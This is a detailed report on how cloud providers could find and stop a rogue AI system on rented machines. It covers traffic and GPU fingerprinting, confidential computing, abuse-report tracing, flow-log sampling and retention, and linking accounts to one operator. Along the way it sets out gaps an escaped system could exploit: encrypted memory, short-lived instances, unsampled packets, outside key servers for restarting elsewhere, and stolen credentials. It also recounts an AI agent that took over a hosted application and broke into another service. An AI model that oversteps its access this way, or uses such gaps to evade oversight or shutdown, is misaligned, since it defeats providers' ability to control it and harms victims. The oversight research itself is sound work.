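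Later research suggests that conclusion is a little too strong. sept-usc's *Wave*, a research tool for overseeing AI models, uses much more detailed GPU counters to sort inference workloads into families. Rahman and Tajdari put its accuracy at 87 to 93 per cent, but taking the measurements slows the work by a factor of 13 to 54. No provider could impose that on all its customers, though it might be able to check a few suspicious machines this way.

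Network traffic is easier to collect. Many services send a model's reply in small pieces as it is generated. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. Models generate text at different speeds and divide it up differently, so each tends to produce its own pattern. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with 10 openly available models. Their classifier identified the right model 97.7 per cent of the time, and 92.2 per cent of the time when there were 20 models to choose from.

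A classifier given only the total size of the replies picked the right model only 23 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for random guessing. The useful information was in how the data arrived in bursts. A provider that records only traffic totals, as AWS does by default, would therefore have to start capturing much finer detail to identify a model this way.

A provider should expect worse results than these, because the researchers ran all the models themselves on one server and every test recording came from a model on the classifier's list. A real provider hosts many models it has never recorded, and a classifier that can only choose from a list will misidentify all of them. Accuracy also fell from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent when the researchers added instructions around the prompts. Agent software routinely adds its own instructions, so the lower figure may be more realistic for agents.

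Pouryousef and colleagues also tried to recognise what groups of agents were doing, which is closer to what a provider would want to know. All the agents used the same model and worked on one of ten kinds of task, such as coding, bargaining or medical reasoning. Their classifier identified the kind of task from encrypted traffic about 85 per cent of the time, so two inference workloads can look different even when they use the same model. But accuracy dropped from 83 to 52 per cent when they trained the classifier on agents organised in one way and tested it on agents organised in another. Knowing that agents are writing code also would not help a provider distinguish an escaped system from an ordinary programming assistant.

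Other researchers have looked for traces inside the data centre, mostly to show that one customer could spy on another. *PAGE404* (2026) offers the clearest test of whether such traces carry over from one provider to another. Timing measurements on a shared machine identified which of 20 language models was running about 94 per cent of the time, but only 72 per cent when the training data came from a different provider's machine. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) shows that timing measurements on a neighbouring GPU can reveal when a model is writing and how long its replies are, but this does little to identify the model.

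In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) worked out the architecture of neural networks (how their layers are arranged) from the electromagnetic signals that GPUs emit, measured from several metres away. The architecture alone may not identify the model, because developers often retrain an existing model for a new purpose without changing its architecture. Network traffic can sometimes distinguish such models. Pouryousef and colleagues included two models built on the same base in their list, and their classifier recognised each at least 96 per cent of the time. They conclude that the traffic pattern reflects the whole system that serves the model, including its software and settings.

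The developer of a stolen model could record the traffic its own copy produces and give the provider that pattern to look for. The provider might still miss the stolen copy if the thief runs it with different software on different chips.

If 500 of a provider's customers were running the same openly available model, even a perfect test for that model would return all 500. The provider would still need an identifier to find a specific customer's workload.

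## What encryption and confidential computing hide from the provider

A provider trying to find one customer among 500 running the same openly available model might want to look inside their machines. Encryption can prevent this, but how much it hides depends on whether it protects data on the network, on disk or in memory.

### On the network, on disk and in memory

Encryption in transit protects data while it travels between two computers. A company that carries the traffic can't read it, but can still see its addresses, timing and volume. The computers at each end can read the data. In a managed model service, the provider runs one of those computers, so it can read customers' prompts.

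Encryption at rest protects data from someone who steals a disk, but not from a provider that holds the keys, as providers often do. Customers who want more protection can keep the keys on their own premises or with another company. Brackett (2025), in *Cloudbusting*, gives the example of a Google service designed to meet a Saudi Arabian requirement of this kind. If another company holds the keys, the customer has to trust that company, because anyone who steals the keys can read the data.

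A provider that copies an encrypted disk without the key cannot read the data. But a computer has to decrypt data before working on it, so the memory of an ordinary virtual machine contains readable copies of the model, the prompts and any passwords in use while the machine is running. A hypervisor with full access to that memory could copy them.

Confidential computing also encrypts memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes confidential computing as protection for data in use, which remained at risk when only networks and disks were encrypted.

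### Shutting out the provider's own staff

A provider can also restrict its staff without encrypting memory, and the weakest method is supervision. Brackett recounts ProPublica's reporting on Microsoft's "digital escorts", people with security clearances who supervised engineers working on US Defense Department systems. Some of those engineers were in China, and the escorts lacked the technical expertise to judge their work. Microsoft has reportedly stopped using China-based engineers for these systems.

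AWS says it has built servers that give its staff no way to read an instance's memory. If so, its investigators can't search the memory of even an ordinary virtual machine. But AWS writes the servers' software, so customers have to trust it not to add such access later. With confidential computing, they trust the chip's manufacturer instead.

### How a confidential virtual machine starts

Suppose a company wants to run a valuable model on a rented machine with an Nvidia GPU, without letting the provider copy the model. AMD (2020) explains the processor's role for its own chips, and Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, explain it for Intel's. The details differ, but the main steps are similar:

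1. The hypervisor asks the processor to set up a protected virtual machine, and the processor gives that machine its own encryption key. On AMD's chips, a hardware random number generator produces the key, and software can't read the registers that store it.
2. The hypervisor loads the starting software into memory. The processor combines the contents into a hash, known as the launch measurement. If anyone had altered the software, the hash would be different.
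3. The machine starts, and the processor encrypts its private memory. A hypervisor that tries to read this memory gets only encrypted bytes. AMD's chips also keep a table of who owns each page of memory, and only the owner can write to it.
4. The GPU joins. It has a unique key built into the chip and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange data through an area of memory that other software on the server can read, so they encrypt the data before putting it there. Newer hardware can use a direct encrypted connection instead.
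5. The virtual machine requests an attestation, a signed report of its launch measurement and the server's configuration. The customer checks that a genuine chip produced the report and that the measurement matches the software it meant to load. An outside service can do the checking, but Swidowski and colleagues stress that the customer has to decide whether the result is good enough.
6. The customer's key server releases the key to the model only if the check succeeds. The virtual machine downloads the encrypted model and decrypts it inside protected memory.

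Nvidia recommends this kind of key server for confidential workloads and treats the cloud provider as part of the untrusted infrastructure. The provider supplies the server, GPU, disk and network, but never has a readable copy of the model.

### Which chips and providers support it

AMD introduced memory encryption for virtual machines in 2016. It later added protection for the processor's registers, and then a version called SEV-SNP that also protects against memory tampering. Intel's equivalent is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions).

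NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs as supported. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs must be paired with a processor that has AMD's or Intel's technology. VentureBeat reported that in January 2026 NVIDIA announced a Rubin system that encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 processors. Earlier products were more limited. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) lists support for single Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and for eight Hopper GPUs working together. Eight GPUs are far too few to train a large model, but a single Blackwell B200 has enough memory for the 140-gigabyte model described earlier.

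Google sells confidential virtual machines and runs a service that checks attestation reports. But its own AI chips, TPUs, don't yet support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A provider may therefore offer confidential computing, but not on the accelerator a customer wants.

Brackett wrote in December 2025 that the hardware and software for attestation were not yet widely available or cost-effective. This may be too pessimistic about GPUs, because Brackett cites a 2022 analysis, and Nvidia opened early access to its confidential mode in 2023. Still, support varies enough from chip to chip that a provider should expect most searches to involve both confidential and ordinary machines.

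### Finding a machine whose contents are hidden

A provider largely can't see the model, the prompts or the agent's files inside a confidential machine, but it can often find the workload without seeing any of these.

The provider can still use an attacker's network address and the time of the attack to find the right instance, because encrypting the instance's memory doesn't change the provider's records. The customer also had to open an account, pay for the machine and launch it through the control plane.

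The table compares what a provider can use to search for a workload on the two kinds of machine, assuming the confidential machine's disk is encrypted with a key the provider doesn't have.

| What the provider could use | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Network address and time | Yes | Yes |
| Account, payment details and launch records | Yes | Yes |
| Location of the server and GPU | Yes | Yes |
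| Power draw and traffic volume | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed GPU performance counters | Sometimes | Not on Nvidia's H100 |
| A known file on disk | If the provider has the disk's key | No |
| A known file or text in memory | If the hypervisor allows access | No |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of overseeing AI hardware and rates the use of providers' billing and usage records as possible today. The main limitation is that each provider's records cover only its own machines, which would be equally true if none of them used confidential computing.

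The provider may be able to work out which program is running inside a confidential machine from its memory access patterns or from performance counters. AMD calls this "fingerprinting" and leaves it out of its threat model, which states the attacks the design should withstand. AMD reasoned in 2020 that a customer's data is usually more sensitive than the name of the program processing it. Knowing the program would help a provider looking for an AI system, but it might not be enough. Two customers could use the same program to run different models, and a model's parameters are part of the data.

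In the H100's confidential mode, Nvidia disables all the chip's performance counters so that nobody can use them to spy on the workload. This would rule out methods such as *Wave* that rely on detailed counters. A power probe outside the chip should still work, and the provider can still measure network traffic.

The provider's main difficulty is confirming a suspicion. If unusual traffic suggests that a customer is running a stolen model, the provider can't check by looking for the model in memory. It has to gather more evidence from outside the machine or act without being sure.

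### Stopping a machine it can't read

According to the manufacturers' own documents, a provider can stop a confidential machine. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can terminate a virtual machine at any time without that machine's consent. Intel says in its TDX white paper that protecting a virtual machine from denial of service by the hypervisor is not a security objective. Swidowski and colleagues explain that the hypervisor controls the resources the machine needs and can withhold them.

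Similarly, *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a set of Nvidia slides, shows that the host loses access to the GPU's protected memory but can still reset the chip.

AMD also deliberately protects the provider's control of the server, promising that a virtual machine can't block the hypervisor from running or make the server unusable. Without that promise, a provider couldn't safely rent out the server, because a faulty or hostile virtual machine could prevent the provider from ever taking it back.

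Providers also have some control over who gets confidential machines. On the H100, the host turns confidential mode on and off, so a provider could reserve it for customers whose identities it has verified. The provider couldn't turn the mode off to look inside a running machine, because the mode can't change while the GPU is in use. If the provider started the GPU in ordinary mode, the customer's attestation check should reveal it.

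A provider can shut down the machine running an AI system, but the system may not stay offline for long. If the customer's key server is outside the provider's control, it can release the model's key to a new machine that passes the same checks, perhaps at another company. The provider can't revoke the key because it never held it.

### What the provider loses

A hypervisor with full access can scan an ordinary virtual machine's memory for malicious code or for part of a stolen model, but on a confidential virtual machine the scan would find only encrypted bytes. The provider can't search for the encrypted version of a known file either, because it doesn't have the key and AMD designed its chips so that identical data encrypts differently at different memory locations.

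AMD says its technology protects only data in use, and recommends that customers also encrypt the whole disk. The provider can still copy the disk, and can read the copy unless the customer has encrypted the disk and keeps the key elsewhere.

Investigators also cannot use a copy of the machine's memory, which is often the only record of which programs were running and which passwords they held. They could copy the encrypted memory, but they could not decrypt it because the key stays inside the processor. Terminating the machine ends the running programs and makes the key useless.

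Pausing the machine would at least avoid that immediate loss. Swidowski and colleagues describe how a provider can suspend a TDX virtual machine, move it to another server and resume it, with its private memory encrypted throughout. But investigators would still need help from the customer or from software already running in the machine to read anything inside it, which makes it harder to stop a workload while keeping the evidence.

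### Using attestation to prove what is running

The same hardware can also give a provider more information, if the customer agrees. An attestation report shows a customer what software the provider's server has loaded. The customer can give the report to the provider or a regulator as proof of what the customer is running.

A customer could prove which model it is running by using serving software that the provider has approved. That software would hash the model file before loading it and include the hash in the signed report. The provider could then check the software and the model against a list without seeing the model's parameters or anyone's prompts.

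Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that further research could let customers prove detailed facts about their workloads in this way. Scher and Thiergart proposed using it to check that a developer deploys the same model that evaluators tested.

An operator hiding a rogue system is unlikely to volunteer a report, but reports from other customers could narrow the search. In the earlier example of one system among 100,000 servers, a test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate wrongly flagged about 1,000 servers. If 95,000 customers with one server each could prove they were running something else, the provider would need to test only the remaining 5,000 servers. The same test would then wrongly flag about 50, few enough to investigate individually.

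That works only if most honest customers take part. The slowdown may be modest, since Nvidia reports minimal overhead in tests of the language model Qwen 3.5 under a range of loads. Nvidia has an interest in selling the feature, but slower inference is probably a smaller obstacle than replacing chips that don't support it.

Customers who use other chips may be unable to take part. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's AI chips as well as Nvidia GPUs. A provider that treated every missing report as suspicious could end up suspecting some of its largest and best-known customers.

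Anyone relying on a report also has to trust the chip that signed it. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in confidential computing hardware and software, including five vulnerabilities in TDX that Google and Intel discovered in 2025 and Intel has since fixed. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips were secure enough against a well-resourced government. Ansari argues that chips used for oversight don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. This standard is closer to how international nuclear inspections work, and it seems reasonable for a cloud provider too, since the provider controls access to the building and most of its customers are not governments.

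A more basic limitation is that even a genuine attestation report may reveal very little about what a workload is doing. When OpenAI's agent took over an application on Modal's servers, a report could have correctly identified the application while it was running the intruder's commands. OpenAI already knew which models it was running, so proof of which model was loaded would not have shown that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

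### How Microsoft acted without reading a customer's data

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled cloud services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry without examining the unit's stored data. The case shows what a provider can establish from its own business records, but it doesn't test confidential computing, because Microsoft cited customer privacy as its reason for not looking.

Microsoft had already investigated allegations that Israel's military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza, including by interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents. Microsoft (2025) reported that it found no evidence of such harm or of any breach of its terms, but warned that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

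On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that a military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use. On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* on 25 September that the investigators had used financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of The Guardian's report and included evidence that Israel's defence ministry was storing data on Azure in the Netherlands and using AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled specific subscriptions and their services, but continued to provide other services to Israel.

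Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that neither the company nor its outside investigators ever accessed the ministry's content. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use followed the rules. Microsoft had enough evidence to decide to cut off services, even though it couldn't independently confirm what was in the recordings.

This supports Heim and colleagues' view that providers can readily act against an account even when they can't identify a specific model inside it. But this account was unusually easy to investigate because Microsoft knew the customer, had a long business relationship with it and could search years of correspondence. A provider has much less to investigate when someone rents one GPU with a stolen card.

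The amount of data was also exceptional. Sources put it at up to 8,000 terabytes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of The Guardian's report. That is about 57,000 times the size of a 140-gigabyte model, and storing one copy of such a model would add little to a customer's storage bill.

Even with these advantages, Microsoft needed outside help to know what to look for. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft also took 50 days after the newspaper's first report to make its announcement. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that report, well before Microsoft cut off the unit's access.

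## Tracing an abuse report to an account before the records expire

Microsoft could investigate Israel's defence ministry because it knew whose account to examine. The victim of an attack usually starts with much less, often just an unfamiliar network address in a few lines of a server log. To trace that address to a customer, the provider needs a chain of records and must use them before they expire.

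### From a log line to an account

Suppose an AI agent on a rented machine breaks into a small company's web server. The trace would go roughly like this:

1. The company copies the attacker's address from its log, along with the time and the source port, a number that distinguishes one connection from others at the same address.
2. It looks up the address in a public registry to find out which provider controls it. For North America the registry is ARIN, whose entry for Amazon's rented machines includes a contact for complaints.
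3. It writes to the provider's abuse desk, the team that handles complaints about customers' activity.
4. The abuse desk looks up which instance had that address at that time. In *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale*, Pauley, Domico and colleagues (2025) explain that cloud providers generally translate between public addresses and private ones inside the data centre. This gives them a central view of which machine has which public address.
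5. The abuse desk then finds the account, because the control plane linked it to the instance at launch.

The lookup depends on how precise the report is. Google tells people reporting abuse that the source address, timestamp and time zone are critical to its investigation. AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* asks for the same details plus the source port, the target and extracts from the victim's log. But AWS's ARIN entry gives a shorter list for companies that send reports automatically, and that list leaves out the source port. Their reports could therefore lack the one detail that separates two machines sharing an address.

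AWS can evidently complete the last two steps. Broadcom's *"Your Amazon EC2 Abuse Report" Email from VMware support* reproduces an AWS notice that gives an account number, an instance number, and the start and end times of the suspicious traffic. The account in that example belonged to VMware, which runs a service for its own customers on AWS's machines, so VMware would have had to continue the trace.

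After finding the account, AWS sends the customer a notice. If the notice sets a deadline and the customer misses it, AWS may suspend the account. The notice gives an innocent customer a chance to fix a hacked machine, but it also warns a customer who committed the abuse. AWS tells the victim when the investigation ends but doesn't share the details, so the victim may never learn who was responsible.

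It is hard to estimate how long this process takes. Google offers reporters a "prompt response", and AWS recommends its web form for the "fastest response", but neither phrase sets a deadline. Customers can also ask AWS for more time to review a complaint. An AI system could keep running while AWS waits for the customer's answer, unless AWS decides to act sooner.

### Three tenants in one hour

AWS warns in the ARIN entry that the activity comes from a "dynamic hosting environment". When a customer deletes an instance, its address normally goes back into a pool, and the provider can give it to another customer.

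A hypothetical provider reuses addresses after two minutes. A translation agency has an address from 14:00 to 14:18, the AI agent has it from 14:20 to 14:41, and a university has it from 14:43 to 15:30. All times are in UTC. The agent attacks at 14:35.

| Time in the victim's report | Who had the address then |
|---|---|
| 14:35 UTC | The agent |
| 14:45 UTC, because the victim's clock is ten minutes fast | The university |
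| "Between 14:00 and 15:00 UTC" | All three tenants |
| 16:35 with no time zone, from a victim in Paris in summer | Whoever had it two hours after the attack, if the provider assumes UTC |

If the provider acts on the second report, it cuts off a university and leaves the agent running.

According to earlier measurements that Pauley and colleagues cite, AWS waits 30 minutes before reusing an address, so three tenants shouldn't have the same one within an hour. The wait also means that if the victim's clock is wrong by less than 30 minutes, the reported time will fall either in the right tenant's period or in the gap before or after it, when nobody had the address. The provider might then find no customer, but it won't find the wrong one. A missing time zone can still shift the reported time by many hours.

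Cloud IP addresses pass quickly from one tenant to another. *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022) describes a study in which over 3 million servers, launched in one AWS region over 101 days, received 1.5 million different addresses, 56 per cent of the available pool. Other cloud services sent these servers more than 5 million messages, often because earlier tenants had left settings that pointed to their old addresses. An investigator who sees suspicious data arriving at an address therefore can't assume that the current tenant asked for it.

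APNIC's *Be careful where you point to* (2019) describes a smaller test at an unnamed provider. The experimenters released an address from one account, tried to obtain it with another, and succeeded in just under 28 minutes.

Providers could reduce the confusion by changing how they assign addresses. Pauley and colleagues simulated several policies, mainly to stop attackers from collecting large numbers of addresses. Always choosing the address that had been idle longest produced the longest gaps between tenants. Another policy gave customers their old addresses back where possible, so even a report with a vague time would often lead to the right customer. But these policies need spare addresses. When more than about 97 per cent of the pool was in use, none could reliably leave even a 30-minute gap.

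### Shared addresses, relays and stolen credentials

An exact time isn't enough to identify a machine if several use the same address at once. Instances that only make outgoing connections can share one public address through a gateway, which uses port numbers to match each reply to the right machine. To trace a connection back through the gateway, an investigator needs the source port and the gateway operator's record of which machine was using it. Many web servers don't log source ports by default, so the victim may never have had the port number.

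If every machine behind the gateway belongs to one account, the provider can still find the account but can't tell which machine to disconnect. In Broadcom's example, AWS's notice listed the ID of the server that ran the gateway, because the customer's traffic left through it.

IP address sharing is common across the internet. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) reports that over 40 per cent of traffic came from less than 2 per cent of active addresses. Some of the heavily shared addresses belonged to proxy services hosted on cloud networks. A proxy relays other people's traffic, so a provider that traces an attack to one has found only the relay's account. To trace the attack further, the proxy's operator would have to search its own records, if it kept any. The problem should shrink as more traffic moves to IPv6, a newer system that has vastly more addresses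 and, in the study, had far fewer heavily shared ones.

Content delivery networks cause similar trouble when the victim has a website's name instead of an attacker's address. These companies store copies of websites close to visitors and pass other requests on to the original server, so a public lookup may find the delivery network instead of the company hosting the site. In *Detecting digital dependence*, Kilpi (2025) combined several kinds of public record to predict the hosts of government websites, and did much better than simple guessing. But Kilpi first needed websites whose hosts were already known, and identifying them took freedom of information requests in three countries.

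Even an accurate trace may end at another victim, as a trace to Modal's customer would have. Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) found that valid accounts and credential abuse were involved whenever attackers got past the edge of a cloud environment. Recorded Future also saw attackers registering their own cloud resources. In those cases, a trace at least leads the provider to an account the attacker controls.

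A hacked customer may also destroy evidence while recovering from the attack. AWS's *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports* recommends rebuilding affected machines from a clean copy instead of trying to repair them. If the customer deletes the old machine before anyone has copied its disk, much of the evidence is lost.

### Flow logs and what sampling misses

Once the provider has found an account, it needs to check that the machine contacted the victim and will want to know what else the machine contacted. A flow log can help with both because it records which addresses exchanged traffic, when, and how much, but not the content.

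When the attacker is an AI agent, the machine's other connections may matter more than the attack traffic. If the agent's programs run on a cheap virtual machine and call a model hosted elsewhere, the flow log could show which AI company received those calls. That company could then search its own logs for calls from the machine's address.

Microsoft's *Virtual network flow logs* includes a sample entry for a short encrypted connection. The machine sent 22 packets (small units of data) and received 33, about 35 kilobytes in total. The entry also gives the time, both addresses and both ports.

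The three largest providers differ in how completely they record such connections. Microsoft says its logs cover all traffic flowing through a customer's virtual network. AWS warns that it may skip some records, for example when it is short of internal capacity. According to Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs*, Google examines only a sample of packets and estimates the rest. The share sampled depends on how busy the physical server is, and customers can't change it.

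Sachs and Raz (2025) report in *VPC Flow Logs* that Google may sample every packet on a quiet server but only one in 1,000 on a very busy one. They also publish the expected error in the packet counts, which can be used to estimate typical sampling rates. If Google samples *c* packets, the error is about 196 ÷ √*c* per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 packets on the median server, they give an error of 7 per cent, so Google must sample about (196 ÷ 7)², or 784, of those packets, which is about 8 per cent.

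If the server picks each packet independently with probability *p*, it misses a connection of *n* packets entirely with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to Microsoft's 55-packet example and to a connection of 1,000 packets.

| Google Cloud server | Packets sampled | Chance of missing a 55-packet connection | Chance of missing a 1,000-packet connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 8% | 1% | Almost none |
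| 90th percentile | 1.1% | 56% | Almost none |
| 99th percentile | 0.33% | 83% | 4% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.13% | 93% | 27% |

Servers at the higher percentiles sample less, typically because they carry more traffic. Machines that train or serve large AI models can move a lot of data, so some of them are probably in the lower rows. Google Cloud may also discard half of the log entries by default, depending on which tool the customer used to set up the log.

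Sampling is unlikely to hide large transfers or repeated contacts. Copying a 140-gigabyte model takes more than 90 million packets, and even a server that samples one in 1,000 would record about 90,000 of them. An agent that makes 100 separate 55-packet calls to a model has less than a one in 1,000 chance of escaping the log altogether, even on the server in the last row. But a single brief login with a stolen password could easily go unrecorded, so a provider can't clear a customer just because the log has no entry for the attack.

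Log entries can also be misleading. Google Cloud samples outgoing packets before they reach the customer's firewall, so the log may include packets that the firewall then blocked. The log doesn't record which side started a connection, so a customer whose machine exchanged traffic with a known criminal server may have been the target.

### How long the records last

The table lists the default record lifetimes from the providers' documentation, including Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* and Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Flow Logs*.

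| Provider | Record | Who switches it on | Default lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Creating, changing and deleting resources | Always on | 90 days |
| AWS | Reading and writing data | Customer | Customer decides |
| AWS | Flow logs | Customer | Customer decides |
| Microsoft | Creating, changing and deleting resources | Always on | 90 days |
| Microsoft | Activity inside a resource, such as database requests | Customer | Customer decides |
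| Microsoft | Flow logs | Customer | Customer decides |
| Google Cloud | Administrative actions and system events | Always on | 400 days, fixed |
| Google Cloud | Reading and writing data | Customer, for most services | 30 days |
| Google Cloud | Flow logs | Customer | 30 days |

Google keeps its basic record more than four times as long as AWS and Microsoft do. Customers of those two can keep their records for longer, up to 12 years with Microsoft, if they arrange it before the records expire.

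All three providers leave it to the customer to switch on flow logs, and a customer planning an attack has no reason to do so. AWS and Microsoft also send the logs to storage that the customer arranges, where the customer may be able to delete them. Flow logs are therefore most likely to exist when the customer is honest, for example when an attacker has hijacked the account of a company with a good security team.

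The logs in the table are organised by account, so an abuse desk can't easily start with them when it doesn't yet know which account to open. It first needs the provider's records of which account had each IP address and when. Providers may also keep internal network records, separate from the flow logs they offer customers, to run and protect their systems. They often don't publish how long they keep the address records or the internal network records. A victim who reports an attack after six months can look up how long Google keeps administrative logs, but may have no way to know whether Google can still link the address to an account.

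### After the machine is gone

Suppose the agent in the example ran on an AWS instance for 12 minutes and then deleted the instance. The data in the instance's memory and local disk is gone. A customer setting determines whether AWS keeps or erases the instance's separate disks. The instance stays in the customer's list of machines for a short time and then disappears.

The control-plane log keeps the launch and deletion for 90 days, and the provider needs a record of the machine's 12 minutes to bill for them. AWS's five-minute readings would capture the machine only two or three times. If nobody had turned on flow logs, the provider could probably tell who rented the machine and when, but would have little evidence of what it did.

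A short-lived function leaves even less evidence. The customer uploads code, and the provider runs it when needed, often for only a few seconds, on a machine the provider chooses. The customer has no instance to examine or disk to copy, and several customers' functions may send traffic from the same address. AWS logs the creation of a function by default, but it treats each run as a data event, which it records only if the customer has asked. Google Cloud's flow logs can cover Cloud Run, its service for running code this way, but only for traffic that goes directly through the customer's virtual network.

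Records can also expire while a machine is still running. According to Microsoft, the activity log is the only place that stores who created a resource. If an intruder uses a stolen password to create a virtual machine in a company's account, and nobody notices for 91 days, the log will no longer contain the login that created it. The provider can still find the account and stop the machine, but it will be harder to work out how the intruder got in and which credentials to revoke.

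### How quickly a victim has to act

Tracing works only if the victim detects and reports the attack before the first of the necessary records expires. If a victim takes 25 days to notice an attack and another 10 to report it, all three providers will still have a log of the machine's launch, but Google's flow logs will have expired under the default settings. Tracing also requires the victim's own logs, so a provider's 400-day records won't help if the victim's server has already deleted its logs after two weeks.

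The 19 days before public confirmation in the Modal case would have fallen within a 30-day limit, but that attack was highly publicised. A small company that finds an odd line in its logs could easily take longer.

Once the abuse desk knows the address and time, it can copy the relevant records before they expire and investigate later. Victims therefore do better to report the address, port and time quickly than to wait until they understand the whole attack.

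Logs may arrive too late to help during an attack. Microsoft's activity log usually takes 3 to 20 minutes to show an event. On AWS's current machines, each flow log entry covers up to a minute of traffic and typically takes about another 5 minutes to reach AWS's monitoring service, or about 10 to reach storage. An instance that exists for five minutes could be gone before its first entry appears. To catch a system while it is running, the provider has to rely on its current list of address assignments, which it needs anyway to route traffic.

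### The argument over keeping records longer

The case for longer retention is that victims sometimes discover attacks late, and no one can recreate a deleted record. Objections to it depend heavily on which record the provider would keep.

Flow logs take up a lot of space. Each line in Microsoft's sample is about 65 characters, and a short connection typically produces one line when it begins and another when it ends. A busy machine that opens 100 connections a second would generate about 1.1 gigabytes a day, or 34 gigabytes a month. Microsoft charges by the gigabyte after the first 5 each month, and charges separately for storage. To keep a month of logs for a million such machines, a provider would have to store about 34 million gigabytes.

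Flow logs are also sensitive, even though they don't record the content of traffic. The log of a clinic's server would show which addresses contacted it and when, and the log of a newspaper's server might expose a source. Anyone who stole the logs or obtained them through a court would learn this too. Nearly all of the people in the logs would have no connection to any attack.

Address assignments take much less space to record. Each record might take 200 bytes, enough for an address, an account number, an instance number, and the start and end times. At that size, records for all 3 million servers in the AWS experiment would total about 0.6 gigabytes, roughly half of what the busy machine's flow log produces in a day. The records show which customer used an address, which matters to anyone who wants to rent a machine anonymously, but they don't show whom the customer communicated with.

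Providers therefore have the strongest case for keeping assignment histories for years, since these are cheap to store and an abuse desk can't start without them. Keeping every customer's flow logs that long is harder to justify. A provider could hold them for a few weeks and preserve a particular customer's logs when a credible report arrives, but only if it was already collecting them without the customer having to turn them on.

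## Linking many accounts to one operator

A successful trace leads to one account. If the operator of an AI system has nine others, suspending that account may not stop the system, so the provider needs to find the rest. Account linking means inferring that one operator runs several accounts.

Providers use a know-your-customer (KYC) check to identify a customer, and account linking to find out whether two customers are the same. Two companies with genuine papers and different directors could both pass a KYC check even if one person controlled both. A shared access key would link two accounts opened in invented names without revealing the operator's name.

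### What connects two accounts

A signal is strong if unrelated customers rarely share it. The same kind of record can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on its details.

| Kind of signal | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The same card pays for both accounts | Both customers use the same bank |
| Contact details | The same phone receives both sign-up codes | Both email addresses come from the same free service |
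| Device | The same laptop signs in to both accounts | Both customers own the same model of laptop |
| Access keys | The same private key opens machines in both accounts | Both customers use the same kind of key |
| Machine image (the template for an instance's disk) | Both accounts use the same privately made image | Both use a popular public image |
| Timing | Machines in both accounts repeatedly start and stop within the same second | Both customers work in the evening |
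| Traffic between accounts | Their machines regularly exchange large amounts of data | Both contact the same well-known website |

A shared network address usually belongs in the weak column, because so many people can be behind one address.

Even strong evidence can have an innocent explanation. A consultant might pay for two clients' accounts with one card, or log in to both from one laptop. Large companies often have a separate account for each team, so having many accounts is no sign of wrongdoing.

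A provider can combine the signals in a graph that links any two accounts with enough shared evidence, then treat each connected cluster as one operator. If A shares a card with B, and B shares a key with C, then A and C are in the same cluster even though they have nothing directly in common. Nine links can therefore connect ten accounts, although ten accounts form 45 pairs.

This makes it easier to find a whole group, but it also spreads mistakes. If A and B belong to one operator and the consultant's laptop wrongly links B to a hospital, all the hospital's accounts join the cluster too.

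### Half a trillion pairs

A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs to compare (1,000,000 × 999,999 ÷ 2). A rule that wrongly links one pair in a billion would make about 500 false links.

How much this matters depends on how many pairs of accounts really share an operator. Suppose 1,000 operators each have 10 accounts and everyone else has one. Then 45,000 pairs share an operator. The table generously assumes that the rule finds all of them.

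| Unrelated pairs the rule wrongly links | False links | Share of links that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 5,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 50,000 | 47% |
| 1 in a million | 500,000 | 8% |

At one error in a million pairs, each account has one false link on average. The clusters stop being useful at roughly this point, because a single giant cluster starts to form once random links average more than one per account. At an average of two, it would contain about 80 per cent of all the accounts. Real errors gather around things like university networks and shared offices rather than occurring at random, and could produce large false clusters at even lower error rates.

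The 500 false links would not necessarily harm 500 customers, because a link between two innocent accounts does no harm until the provider acts on it. If all 10,000 accounts in the example's real clusters were abusive, they would make up 1 per cent of the total, and only about 10 of the 500 false links would connect an abusive account to an innocent customer.

A provider would struggle to show that its rule wrongly links only one in a billion unrelated pairs of accounts. To expect even one error, it would have to test a billion such pairs, which requires about 45,000 accounts that it knows all have different operators.

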